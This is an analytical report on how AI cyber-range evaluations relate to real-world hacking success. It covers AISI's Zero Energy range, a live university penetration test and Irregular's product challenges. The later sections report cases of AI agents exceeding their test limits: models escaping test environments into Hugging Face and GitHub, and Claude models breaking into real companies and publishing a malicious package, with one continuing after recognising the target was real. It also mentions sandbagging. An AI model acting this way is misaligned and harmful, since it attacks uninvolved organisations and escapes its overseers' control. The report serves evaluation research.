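| Updates from before September 2026 | More recent updates | Up |
| Router fault that exposed internal services | Outer machines to break into first | Up |
| No internet access | Tools, manuals and research online | Down |
| Limited budget and tooling | Whatever the intruder can afford | Down |
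| No human partner | An expert who steers the agent | Down |
| Small network | Thousands of machines | Unclear |
| Everything on the company's own premises | Cloud services and cloud logins | Unclear |
| No users | Employees who can be deceived or raise the alarm | Unclear |
| No old systems | Forgotten servers, at least in some companies | Unclear |
| One password hash as the goal | Theft, extortion or sabotage | Unclear |

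A score of 12 out of 12 may overestimate the success rate against real companies, but it can't underestimate it, because no success rate can exceed 100%. Internet access or an expert partner could still have made the runs faster and cheaper, or helped the models break into a network where they would otherwise fail.

The lack of a security team is probably the biggest reason to think it is too high. Endpoint protection did not stop the models, but nobody was there to respond to anything it detected. Speed makes no difference to the solve rate on an undefended range, but it would if a team were on duty. If the team had a 5% chance each hour of finding and expelling the agent, 45% of attacks lasting 15.4 hours would survive, but only 11% of those lasting 42.6 hours. The fastest run would have a 76% chance of surviving. The 5% is invented, and a faster model would gain less if the risk depended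 on how many actions it took rather than how long it spent in the network.

Credential Guard isolates the login secrets in a Windows machine's memory, so that an intruder who has taken over the machine can't simply copy them. AISI switched it off, along with the wider set of Windows protections it belongs to, because they did not work well on virtual machines. Credential Guard would have made lateral movement harder, but it doesn't protect the database of hashes on a domain controller, the server that manages a domain's accounts. It might therefore have blocked only some routes to the goal.

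The age of the updates matters only if the models used a flaw that a later update fixed. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, when the software was more than two months behind. A careful company would have installed newer updates by then. But the test could understate what the models can do against careless companies, which might be further behind than the range.

Zero Energy's lack of old systems raises a similar uncertainty. It makes the network harder to attack than a typical company's, but makes no difference if the targets of interest are companies that have removed theirs.

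AISI acknowledged that a network without cloud services is unusual today. A company that manages its logins in the cloud may not be vulnerable to the techniques that worked against Zero Energy's Windows servers, but cloud services have weaknesses too. An earlier AISI exercise on a copy of its research platform showed that models can chain such weaknesses together. The two tests don't show which kind of network is easier for an agent to attack.

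The narrow goal could also make the test either overstate or understate what agents can do. A thief would still have to find the valuable files and get them out unnoticed, which the test did not require. But many intruders can do serious damage without controlling a whole domain, so the test required more than they need.

### The fault in the router

AISI had meant the agents to start outside the protected part of the network and break into its outward-facing machines first. They didn't need to, because a misconfigured router let them make their connections look as if they came from inside the range, according to Help Net Security. They could then reach protected services and domain controllers directly from their starting machine, though they still had no passwords. AISI, quoted by Mathur, called this a position of "assumed compromise", a security-testing term for an exercise that starts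 as though an intruder had already got in.

The result therefore covers less of an attack than AISI intended. It shows that the Astra models could go from access to internal services, without an account, to control of the research domain, but not how often they would have got that far by breaking into the outer machines.

The models arguably deserve some credit for finding the fault, which Diario TI reports AISI's own review of the range had missed. Real networks contain mistakes of this kind, and an intruder who notices one will use it. The fault therefore made Zero Energy more realistic as a model of an ordinary company's network, and the result is misleading only for networks without a similar fault.

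The fault also affects how surprising the result is. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Models solved it the first time AISI used it. But the prediction was about the network AISI thought it had built, and the December result doesn't show whether the models could have solved that network in 2026.

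### Who could use the capability

The disabled safeguards don't belong in the table. Safeguards affect who can use the model's underlying skill to attack someone, but they don't change that skill or the network.

OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The public version has stricter safeguards against dangerous requests, and users who want broader help with security work must pass additional checks. AISI's test doesn't measure how hard it would be for an ordinary customer to get past these safeguards.

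This protection may not last long, because developers can't enforce safeguards on models that people run on their own computers. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects models that anyone can download to reach a similar level during 2027. He based this on AISI's finding that such models are four to six months behind the leading ones. That would mean between mid-March and mid-May, counting from GPT-6.2 Astra's release in mid-November. The estimate depends on the gap staying the same for the kind of research the Astra models did on Zero Energy, which AISI had not seen before.

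### Two official readings

AISI thinks the models can do more than it observed. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's advice to read the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI pointed to the models' new behaviour and said that larger budgets, better software around the model or human guidance could improve the results. In April, by contrast, it had stressed that its ranges were easier targets than real networks.

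The NCSC's companion post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), sounds more cautious about what the test proves. In passages quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh wrote that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK companies' networks on their own.

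These readings are compatible because they are about different things. AISI's statement is about the elicitation ceiling, the most that the models could achieve with the best tools, budget and guidance. Haigh's statements are about how often the models would succeed against real organisations. He said that the test settles little for well-defended organisations. For British companies in general, he relied on the NCSC's knowledge of how they usually protect themselves, and on his view that Zero Energy may be more secure than many of their networks.

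AISI's lower bound on what the models can do applies only to networks like the one they attacked, which had a router fault and was missing Windows protections. They might do worse on a network with those gaps closed. AISI did not claim otherwise, and it named several obstacles that a real attacker would face, including the safeguards, getting into the network, and avoiding or outpacing any security team.

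Haigh's inference about ordinary companies also has a gap. A network can be better protected than most in the ways that Zero Energy was and still be easier for an agent to attack, for instance because it is small or has no cloud services. But his claim holds if only some share of networks is vulnerable, and he put no number on that share. With many thousands of companies, some without a security team, it would be surprising if the share were zero.

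Much of the NCSC's advice concerns parts of an attack that the test left out. Haigh told organisations to remove unnecessary internet access, which makes it harder for attackers to get in, and to monitor their systems continuously, which gives defenders a chance to respond. According to Diario TI, he thinks attacks like these would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. He also advised treating any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

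### Starting outside and inside

AISI has announced a new version of Zero Energy with stronger isolation between parts of the network and two starting positions, one outside and one inside. This will separate whether a model can get into the network from what it can do once it is there, two factors that the router fault mixed up.

For example, if a model reached the goal in 90% of the runs that started inside the network and 36% of those that started outside, it would seem to have broken in about 40% of the time. AISI could check this estimate by counting the outside runs in which the model got in. The count might not match the estimate exactly, because an agent that has broken in may have collected useful passwords on the way or used up much of its budget.

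The inside starting position resembles the one the Astra models had by accident. If the same models, with the same budget and tools, solved fewer runs from there than before, the stronger isolation would be the most likely reason. AISI also expects to test models from other developers. To measure how a model fares against a security team from either starting position, AISI would need further runs with defenders on the same network.

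## What happens on real networks

Nearly all the networks described so far exist only for testing. AI agents have also attacked real systems, sometimes with the owner's permission, sometimes for spies or criminals, and sometimes by accident. Real systems don't have the simplifications of a test range, but the evidence from them has other gaps, because defenders may hold back in authorized tests, and outside tests usually only successful attacks become known.

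### A live university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had AI agents and ten security professionals look for weaknesses in a large university's computer science network. The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets, five of which were reachable only through a VPN. Everyone had a student-level account and could demonstrate the weaknesses they found as long as they did no damage. The professionals worked for up to ten hours, and only the agents' first ten hours counted.

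The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervisor model that gives tasks to helper agents, and a module that tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version used GPT-5 throughout. The other switched between supervisor models from three developers and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the helpers. Each weakness earned points for how hard it was to find and exploit, plus points for how much damage it could do.

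| Participant | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 of 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 of 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS placed second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. That result doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, because this version would also have come second on damage alone and third on difficulty alone. But it comes from a single run, and the GPT-5 version finished seventh. The paper's abstract compares ARTEMIS at $18 an hour with a professional at $60, but $18 is the cost of the GPT-5 version. The second-place version cost $59 an hour.

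ARTEMIS also made more false claims. Of its 22 submissions, seven were invalid or duplicates, compared with two of the professionals' 71. In one case, it reported that a default password had worked because the server returned a code that usually means success, but the server had only sent it back to the login page. On a range, a false claim usually doesn't affect the score, which depends on flags or machines taken. On a real network, it would waste an intruder's time, and a company using the agent to test its own network would have to check every report.

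Graphical tools were another problem for ARTEMIS. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could control a Windows machine through TinyPilot, a device that displays a computer's screen in a web browser. ARTEMIS found the device too, but struggled with the graphical interface, reported some minor faults and moved on. A range on which every step works from the command line would hide this handicap. In another case, the command line was an advantage. An old server's management page used encryption so outdated that modern browsers would not load it, and the professionals gave up, while both versions of ARTEMIS got in.

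Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses that professionals had found but ARTEMIS had missed. The hints came in five levels, and it found each weakness with at least one of them. They concluded that it had more trouble recognising weaknesses than exploiting them. Similarly, details of the weaknesses had raised the scores of all the AgentCyberRange agents, while a map of the network had hardly helped.

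### What the university test measured

The university's IT staff knew about the test, watched the network, and approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked. The findings therefore probably overstate what either humans or agents could have done against the university's usual defences, though nobody can say by how much without a count of the flagged actions. The approvals don't make the comparison between humans and agents unfair, provided that staff treated both alike.

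Other conditions held the participants back. They had ten hours, while a penetration test usually takes one to two weeks, and the rules excluded phishing and anything likely to lock accounts or disrupt services.

The study mostly measured the search for footholds, whereas The Last Ones starts from one. The student account and VPN access did give participants a head start, though. The best professionals tended to use a weakness to get deeper into the network, while ARTEMIS usually reported it straight away and went on to something else. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well it can move laterally.

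The test shows that a reasonably well-kept network can offer many ways in. The university scanned for vulnerabilities every month and had strict rules on updates, yet every professional found at least one critical weakness that gave system or administrator access. Both versions of ARTEMIS found critical weaknesses too, including default passwords on equipment for managing servers. Most of the other weaknesses were each found by only one or two participants, which suggests that many more remained. ARTEMIS also reported research servers that were already hosting malware, which a freshly restored test range doesn't have.

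### Real products and a real cloud

FrontierCyber, Irregular's test on current products, doesn't use planted weaknesses, but it doesn't include a network either. The table compares it with the company's tests on simulated targets.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Complete simulated attacks | 27% | 59% |
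| Real products, all 226 challenges | 15% | 38% |
| Real products, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real products, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real products, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real products, elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on short network simulations but on only 86 of the 226 challenges with real products. These figures can't be used to convert one kind of score into the other, because the tasks differ in more than realism. A challenge with a real product can require finding a new flaw, while a network simulation may require only known techniques.

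Irregular assigned the difficulty levels in advance, and both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Either the predictions were inaccurate or different things are hard for experts and models. Range designers who rank the steps of an attack by difficulty may make the same mistake.

The evasion scores matter most for comparing test ranges with defended networks. Between the two models, success on real products more than doubled, but evasion barely changed. The whole improvement counts on an unmonitored range, but an agent that is no better at hiding might gain much less on a monitored network. Undefended ranges could therefore overstate how fast the danger to well-monitored companies is growing. GPT-6 Astra's speed weakens this argument, because defenders have less time to detect a faster agent.

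Irregular reports that the model's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets, but does not define "fully hardened." In one of its examples, GPT-6 Astra found a new flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code, but the browser's sandbox, which isolates web content from the rest of the computer, was switched off for the test. With the sandbox on, as it normally is, an intruder would have needed a second flaw to escape it.

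Another flaw, in a widely used open-source database, affected even the latest release at the time and let an attacker who could reach a vulnerable server over the network run commands on it. A discovery like this affects every network that exposes such a server, so a model's chances of success on different networks are not independent. A model might fail against a hundred companies one week, then discover a single flaw and succeed against many of them the next.

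AISI's search for flaws in its research platform comes closer to an attack on a working network. The test copy had the same flaws as the live platform, and AISI's engineers had not known about the main one. They thought a routine review would probably have missed the five-step chain that exploited it. AISI compared the skills involved to those it tests on its ranges.

The exercise was a defender's task, though, and only partly resembled an intrusion. AISI used three methods over two weeks, for less than £1,000 in tokens. In the first, a coding agent reviewed the platform's private source code, which an outside intruder would rarely have. This method was the easiest to start and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit, and engineers spent so long sorting them that it became the most labour-intensive of the three. In the second, an agent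 probed the system by itself. In the third, a security researcher directed the model and approved each action.

Both the autonomous agent and the researcher working with a model found the main flaw. This is good evidence that current models can find a real, unplanned route through a defended cloud system when they start with legitimate access. AISI did not name the models or report how many attempts failed, so the result can't be compared with any model's solve rate on The Last Ones.

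### Intrusions that people directed

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case outside a test. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. A few of the attacks succeeded.

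According to The Decoder, the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes that the claim met with scepticism. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't mean the AI would have achieved 80% to 90% as much alone. People ran the campaign, and a few human decisions, such as which organisation to attack or which lead to follow, can determine whether the rest of the work succeeds. The campaign shows what people and a model could do together, which the ranges described here don't measure.

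Criminals using AI can break into real networks with simple attacks. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking attacker who used several commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries over about five weeks in early 2026. The attacker got in through management pages that the firewalls' owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords, and did not exploit any flaw in the firewalls' software.

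In some cases, the attacker went on to break into the victim's Active Directory and steal its password database, an attack similar to the one The Last Ones simulates. But TechCentral.ie quotes Amazon's security chief as writing that the attacker moved on to easier targets after meeting stronger defences. An agent on a range has only one target, so it can't do this. A modest success rate per network may be enough for an intruder who doesn't care which victims it gets.

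### Companies breached by accident

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own hacking evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had broken into three real organisations across six of those runs. The prompts said the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the environments.

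In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. It had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead, took credentials, and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another run, an internal research model couldn't reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others, and broke into one company's web application.

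Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public collection, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later concluded that all 15 probably belonged to security companies that examine new packages. One company's system leaked credentials, which the model used to get into that company's live database.

The attacks began from the open internet, so they included getting a foothold, a step that The Last Ones leaves out. They also required little skill. Apart from the malicious package, Claude mostly relied on weak passwords, pages that required no login, and other well-known methods. None of the companies' networks had been designed as a puzzle, and some were apparently easier to enter than the simulated targets. A scoring program that checked only for the planted flag could have recorded a failure even when the model had broken into a real company.

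Some of those would have been false failures. Anthropic has since built tests that imitate the incidents, including a task that can only be solved by going outside the permitted systems. If the original targets were also unreachable, the models' difficulties inside the simulation are not evidence of how skilled they are.

The incidents also provide rare evidence about real defenders who did not know a test was going on. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion. The software collection's security system removed the malicious package within about an hour, but too late to prevent the leak. These cases probably make defenders look worse than they are, because Anthropic was looking for runs in which the model got in, which would exclude any company that blocked it early.

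Google confirmed a similar case in September. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran. It guessed a password at one company and found login details in public records for the other two. In July, OpenAI's models did something much harder. They used a previously unknown flaw to leave their test environment, then got into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* adds that these agents coordinated through a message board, whereas an agent on AISI's ranges works alone.

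According to Google, Gemini stopped in all three cases when it realised the companies were real. Anthropic's research model also stopped, but Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. When an agent stops, the case shows that it could get in but not how far it would have gone.

On a range, unlike on a real network, the model usually has every reason to believe that no one will be harmed. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with altered evidence and found that hints of a real internet connection hardly changed what the model did. But when a line stated plainly that a server was live and not part of a simulation, the model never uploaded the package by its original method. A range result may therefore overstate what someone could achieve with a model trained to refuse to attack targets that are clearly real. It wouldn't overstate what that person could achieve by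 passing the target off as a simulation, or by using a model without such training.

### The attempts that nobody counted

These intrusions prove that some real networks fall to AI agents, with or without human direction. They can't show how often, because a success rate needs a count of attempts. If $N$ is the number of attempts, $p$ the success rate and $r$ the share of successes that become public, the number of known successes is about

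$$K = N \times p \times r.$$

Suppose 100 break-ins are publicly known and half of all break-ins become public. The total would be 200, which could have come from 1,000 attempts with a success rate of 20% or 10,000 with a rate of 2%. If the number of known break-ins doubled, agents might have become twice as good, twice as many people might be using them, or companies might have become better at noticing break-ins.

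The 600 compromised firewalls, for example, represent a 10% success rate if the attacker tried 6,000 and a 0.1% success rate if the attacker tried 600,000. The attacker gave up on better-defended networks, so these would be overrepresented among the failures, and the known victims are also a poor guide to the average network.

Anthropic's 141,006 runs can't serve as the missing count of attempts, because they include every run that might have reached the internet, whether or not the model attacked anything there. Dividing the six runs by that number therefore gives a success rate that is far too low, about one in 23,500. The 9,000 targets that the research model scanned can't serve as the count either, because scanning a machine is not a serious attempt to break into it, and the model had no need to try the rest once it had found a way into one.

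Even the number of successes is uncertain. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, because its first search had missed some of the runs with internet access. It then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no others of similar severity. Few victims could do such a search, and a count based on victims' reports would have left out the two organisations that had noticed nothing.

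The espionage campaign comes closest to having a usable count, with about thirty targets, but Anthropic said only that a small number of the attacks succeeded. Three successes would be a rate of about 10%, and six would be about 20%. Either rate would describe only one group, which had human operators, used an older model and chose its own targets.

AI developers are in the best position to count attempted attacks, because their records include the ones that failed. A developer could randomly sample the accounts it bans for hacking, list every organisation those accounts were used to attack, and ask each organisation what happened. This would still miss attackers who ran a model on their own computers, and some organisations would not know.

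### What a matched comparison would need

To find out how results on ranges relate to results on real networks, evaluators would have to run the same model version on both, with the same tools, budget, instructions and starting position. They would also have to use the same definition of success, such as control of the main administrator account, and count every attempt, including those that a safety monitor stopped.

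Testers would have to choose the real networks from a defined class of targets, ideally at random, because companies that volunteer for an AI attack are probably more confident in their security than those that refuse. The security teams should not know when the attack will happen, but a few people must, so that they can stop it if it threatens to do damage.

Testing on one real network would not be enough. If the model succeeds 60% of the time on ranges and 30% on real networks, evaluators would need about 42 attempts of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The real attempts should each be on a different network. Evaluators can attack a range repeatedly in the same state, but they can't do this with a real network because an owner who learns of a weakness will want to fix it.

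No published study appears to meet these conditions. The closest is by Lin and colleagues, who ran some of the same agents on both the university network and Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles.

| Agent | Cybench puzzles solved | University network score |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 |

With the same model, ARTEMIS and CyAgent did almost equally well on the puzzles, with success rates consistent with a difference of one puzzle out of 37. On the university network, ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as high as CyAgent. Lin and colleagues attribute this to ARTEMIS's software, which helps with planning and long-running work that short puzzles hardly require. CyAgent did better with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4 on the puzzles, but worse on the network. This reversal could easily be chance, since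 each agent had only one run on the network.

One agent in the study, Incalmo, had done well on simulated networks, reaching at least one goal in 37 of 40 MHBench networks. At the university, it got stuck while still exploring the network and found nothing. The comparison is imperfect because Incalmo used Claude Sonnet 4 on MHBench and GPT-5 at the university, and the real network was more than a hundred times as large. Still, the result fits the suspicion that Incalmo's tools suited the networks its designers had built. A high score on one family of simulated networks may not carry over to a real one.

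It would be cheaper to copy a real network and attack both the original and the copy. Lin and colleagues plan to build replicas that researchers can run repeatedly. If an agent did better on the replica, evaluators could add what was missing, such as users or old equipment, one thing at a time until the results matched. AISI already had a faithful copy of its own platform but, for good reason, attacked only the copy.

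With little extra work, tests like the university's could also reveal more about defenders. IT staff who let flagged actions continue could record the time of the first one. The agent's progress by then is what it would have achieved if staff had expelled it at the first alert. Against defenders who act only on alerts, the agent should achieve at least that much, but no more than it did in the full test, where nobody intervened.

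Evaluators are moving away from such realism because of safety concerns. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* reports that AISI had its own incident, in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI gained unauthorised access to GitHub, a site for sharing software. AISI responded by monitoring its tests live and tightening limits on internet access.

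## When a result is a lower bound, an upper bound or neither

Until someone compares simplified test networks with real ones under matched conditions, readers have to judge from how a test was set up whether its result is too high or too low. The result could be a lower bound, an upper bound or neither, and each view has serious supporters.

### Three readings

The argument for treating a result as a lower bound is that evaluators try only a few of the ways to use a model. An attacker with better tools, more money or an expert partner could do at least as well, because they could always fall back on the evaluator's simple set-up. AISI took this view of its Zero Energy result, writing that the models' capabilities "likely exceed" what it had reported, according to Engadget.

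A result from a simplified network can be read as an upper bound because real companies have alerts and staff who can throw an intruder out, so an agent that struggles without these obstacles should do even worse with them. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 new challenges from different stages of an attack. The model solved 12 of them, but none of the 12 rated hard, and succeeded in 16% of 1,270 attempts. They concluded that it could neither carry out a complete attack nor help significantly with a high-impact one. They implicitly relied on the upper-bound reading, since their conclusion follows only if real attacks are at least as hard as the challenges.

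The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, supports treating a result as neither a lower nor an upper bound. It warns that a benchmark can overstate a model's performance if the model saw the test during training, and can understate the real danger if evaluators fail to bring out the model's full ability or the model gets stuck on something a person could easily have handled. This reading requires no assumption about which errors are larger, but it gives no guidance on how to use a score, even when most of the errors are in the same direction.

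The first two readings can both be right about the same result. Suppose a model solves a range 60% of the time, would solve it 80% of the time with the best tools and budget, and would succeed against 20% of companies with a good security team. The 60% is then a lower bound on how often the model could solve the range and an upper bound on its success rate against those companies. The two readings conflict only if they are about the same quantity and the same kind of target.

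### Conditions for a bound

An agent's success rate on a range is an upper bound on its success rate in the field if nothing missing from the range would help an intruder and the test itself doesn't hold the agent back. It is a lower bound if nothing missing would hinder an intruder and the test doesn't provide anything a real intruder would lack, such as a foothold or a guaranteed route.

A single exception can invalidate a bound. The effect of one change can also depend on the others. For instance, security software normally hinders an intruder but helps one who can take it over.

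If the target class is all companies, a result on The Last Ones is neither a lower bound nor an upper bound. For firms without security staff, the range's lack of defenders is realistic, but its lack of old servers and careless users makes the result too low. The result would be close to a lower bound if nearly all such firms had a route to the goal, because the path planted in the range would then give the agent little advantage. For a bank with a capable security team, well-trained employees and few old systems, most of what the range leaves out would hinder an intruder, so the result is closer to an upper bound.

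The conditions apply to the true success rate on the range, which is hard to estimate from a handful of runs. Three successes in ten are compatible with true rates from 7% to 65%. A cautious evaluator would use 65% to set an upper bound on the field success rate and 7% to set a lower bound.

### An example with odds

When a test leaves out both help and obstacles, the direction of the error depends on their relative size. Odds, the number of successes for each failure, are convenient for comparing them. A success rate of 60% means six successes for every four failures, or odds of 1.5. A rate of 60% can't double, but odds can be multiplied by any positive number and still correspond to a possible success rate:

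$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{\text{odds}}{1+\text{odds}}.$$

In this invented example, defenders cut the odds to an eighth, and better tools and human help then raise them again.

| Situation | Odds | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Range without defenders | 1.5 | 60% |
| Defenders cut the odds to an eighth | 0.19 | 16% |
| Tools and human help then multiply them by 4 | 0.75 | 43% |
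| Tools and human help multiply them by 16 instead | 3 | 75% |

Defenders hinder the intruder while tools and help assist it, so whether the 60% is too high or too low depends on the sizes of these effects. They cancel out if tools and help multiply the odds by 8. The 60% is too high if tools and help multiply the odds by only 4, and too low if they multiply them by 16.

Some published results allow a rough estimate of how much agents gain from help. Liu and colleagues gave agents hints about weaknesses, both in web applications and on their ranges. With hints, GPT-5.5's success rate on the web applications rose from 16.1% to 33.0%. The table compares this with results from earlier sections.

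| Change | Success rate | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Hints about weaknesses on ranges, GPT-5.5 | 31.7% to 46.3% | 1.9 |
| Hints about weaknesses in web applications, GPT-5.5 | 16.1% to 33.0% | 2.6 |
| Budget raised from 2 to 50 million tokens, AISI's example | 5% to 30% | 8 |
| Incalmo's tools, Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 to 37 of 40 networks | 152 |

These multipliers come from different models and tasks, so they can't be combined into one correction. Incalmo's is probably unusually large because its tools suited the test networks. Still, an evaluator who assumed a multiplier of 4 could have been wrong by a factor of two in one direction and almost forty in the other. The comparisons of defended and undefended networks don't provide a similar figure for defenders, because their results are mostly counts of machines or flags from single runs.

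A perfect score has no finite odds, so the calculation has to start from the range of true success rates compatible with it. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 74%. If defenders cut the odds of success to an eighth, a 74% rate would fall to 26%, while a 100% rate would stay at 100%. The perfect score alone therefore doesn't show whether the model would usually fail or always succeed against such defenders.

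### Why effects may not multiply

Two kinds of help may solve the same problem. If an agent is stuck because it missed a password, a human partner or a better search tool might find it, but having both would help little more than having one. Other advantages strengthen each other. A large budget does little for an agent that a defender expels in the first hour, but it helps much more if the agent can also stay hidden.

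Defenders don't have a fixed effect either. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on the network and the quality of the defenders' actions, as well as on whether defenders are present. A tool that makes an agent faster might also make it easier to detect, so the multiplier measured on an undefended range could be wrong for a monitored company.

Applying an odds multiplier to an average over different networks can also give the wrong prediction. Suppose a model solves undefended networks 60% of the time. Half of the target class has no defenders, and in the other half defenders stop every attack, so the average success rate is 30%. Better tools multiply the odds of success by four on the undefended networks and make no difference on the others. The success rate rises to 86% in the first half and stays at zero in the second, for an average of 43%. Multiplying the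 odds of the 30% average by four would have predicted 63%.

Evaluators can avoid this mistake by estimating the effects separately for each kind of network and averaging the success rates afterwards. That requires knowing how common each kind is.

### Success and failure as evidence

A single genuine success proves that a model can do the task under the conditions of the test. A failure is harder to interpret because the model may have lacked the skill, run out of tokens or hit a fault in the test. What either result implies for a real target also depends on whether the target is harder or easier to attack than the test network.

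| Compared with the target, the range is | A success on the range | A failure on the range |
|---|---|---|
| Easier in every relevant way | Leaves the target uncertain | Supports inability against the target, if it is not a false failure |
| Harder in every relevant way | Supports ability against the target | Leaves the target uncertain |
| Easier in some ways, harder in others | Depends on the size of the differences | Depends on the size of the differences |

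Failure on one range is weak evidence that a model can't take over any network. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones but took over the whole undefended military range. These results don't conflict, because the two ranges had different requirements and time limits.

### How to argue that a model is incapable

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes what is needed to argue soundly that a model is too weak to add unacceptable cyber risk, even without safeguards. This inability argument is a type of safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The paper's contributors included researchers at AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, and at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

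Goemans and colleagues start their argument with specific ways a model could cause harm, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, the attacker is a data analyst or engineer with little security training, up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The developer has to show that the model can't help this person find or exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as someone with one to three years of security experience. They recommend testing the easiest kinds of harm first, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to enable harder ones.

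The developer then chooses test tasks to stand in for the real attack, such as capture-the-flag challenges. A task is adequate only if a model's failure on it means the real danger is of no concern. Developers also need to know how people of different skill levels would score without the model, so they can tell which scores show that it provides useful help. Experiments could measure this, but volunteers may not have the motivation or the practical constraints of real attackers.

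Finally, the developer has to rule out that the model would have done better with better prompts and tools. Goemans and colleagues say the effort this requires depends on the attacker. A test of what an amateur could do with the model needs only the tools an amateur could be expected to use, while a test for a government agency needs the best known methods. Under the most demanding standard, evaluators keep improving prompts and tools until they see no more false failures and further work brings little gain. They must also consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. AISI has since tested ten methods for detecting it.

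The template lists reasons the argument might still fail, called defeaters. Commercial pressure might lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on. Attackers may keep their best tools secret, and governments may have private training data that would improve the model. Goemans and colleagues suggest compensating with conservative thresholds, so that a developer stops claiming inability well before the model reaches the dangerous level.

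Such caution requires many runs. Suppose a developer wants to claim that a model would succeed in fewer than 10% of real attacks, and thinks that attackers with better tools could multiply its odds of success by four. The model's true success rate in the test must then be below 2.7%. To be 95% confident of that, the developer needs at least 110 runs without a success, compared with 29 if attackers had no better tools. Ten failed runs on The Last Ones are far fewer than either number, and are compatible with a true success rate of 31%.

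If Rodriguez and colleagues spread the attempts in the Gemini study evenly, the model failed about 300 times on the hard challenges, so chance is unlikely to explain why it solved none of them. The study is weaker on whether the challenges were easier than real attacks and whether better tools would have helped. The claim that the model couldn't significantly assist an attacker also needs more support. Goemans and colleagues treat experiments with human users as a separate kind of test, because a model that fails alone might still help someone who can correct its mistakes.

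The template also applies only to known kinds of attack. For new kinds, it relies on monitoring after release and a plan to withdraw the model in an emergency. A developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. The template's approach to new kinds of attack matters more now that the Astra models have devised their own techniques on Zero Energy.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

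Developers use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking if it meets either of two conditions, one about unknown flaws in many critical systems and the other about new attack strategies. Both conditions refer to "hardened" targets.

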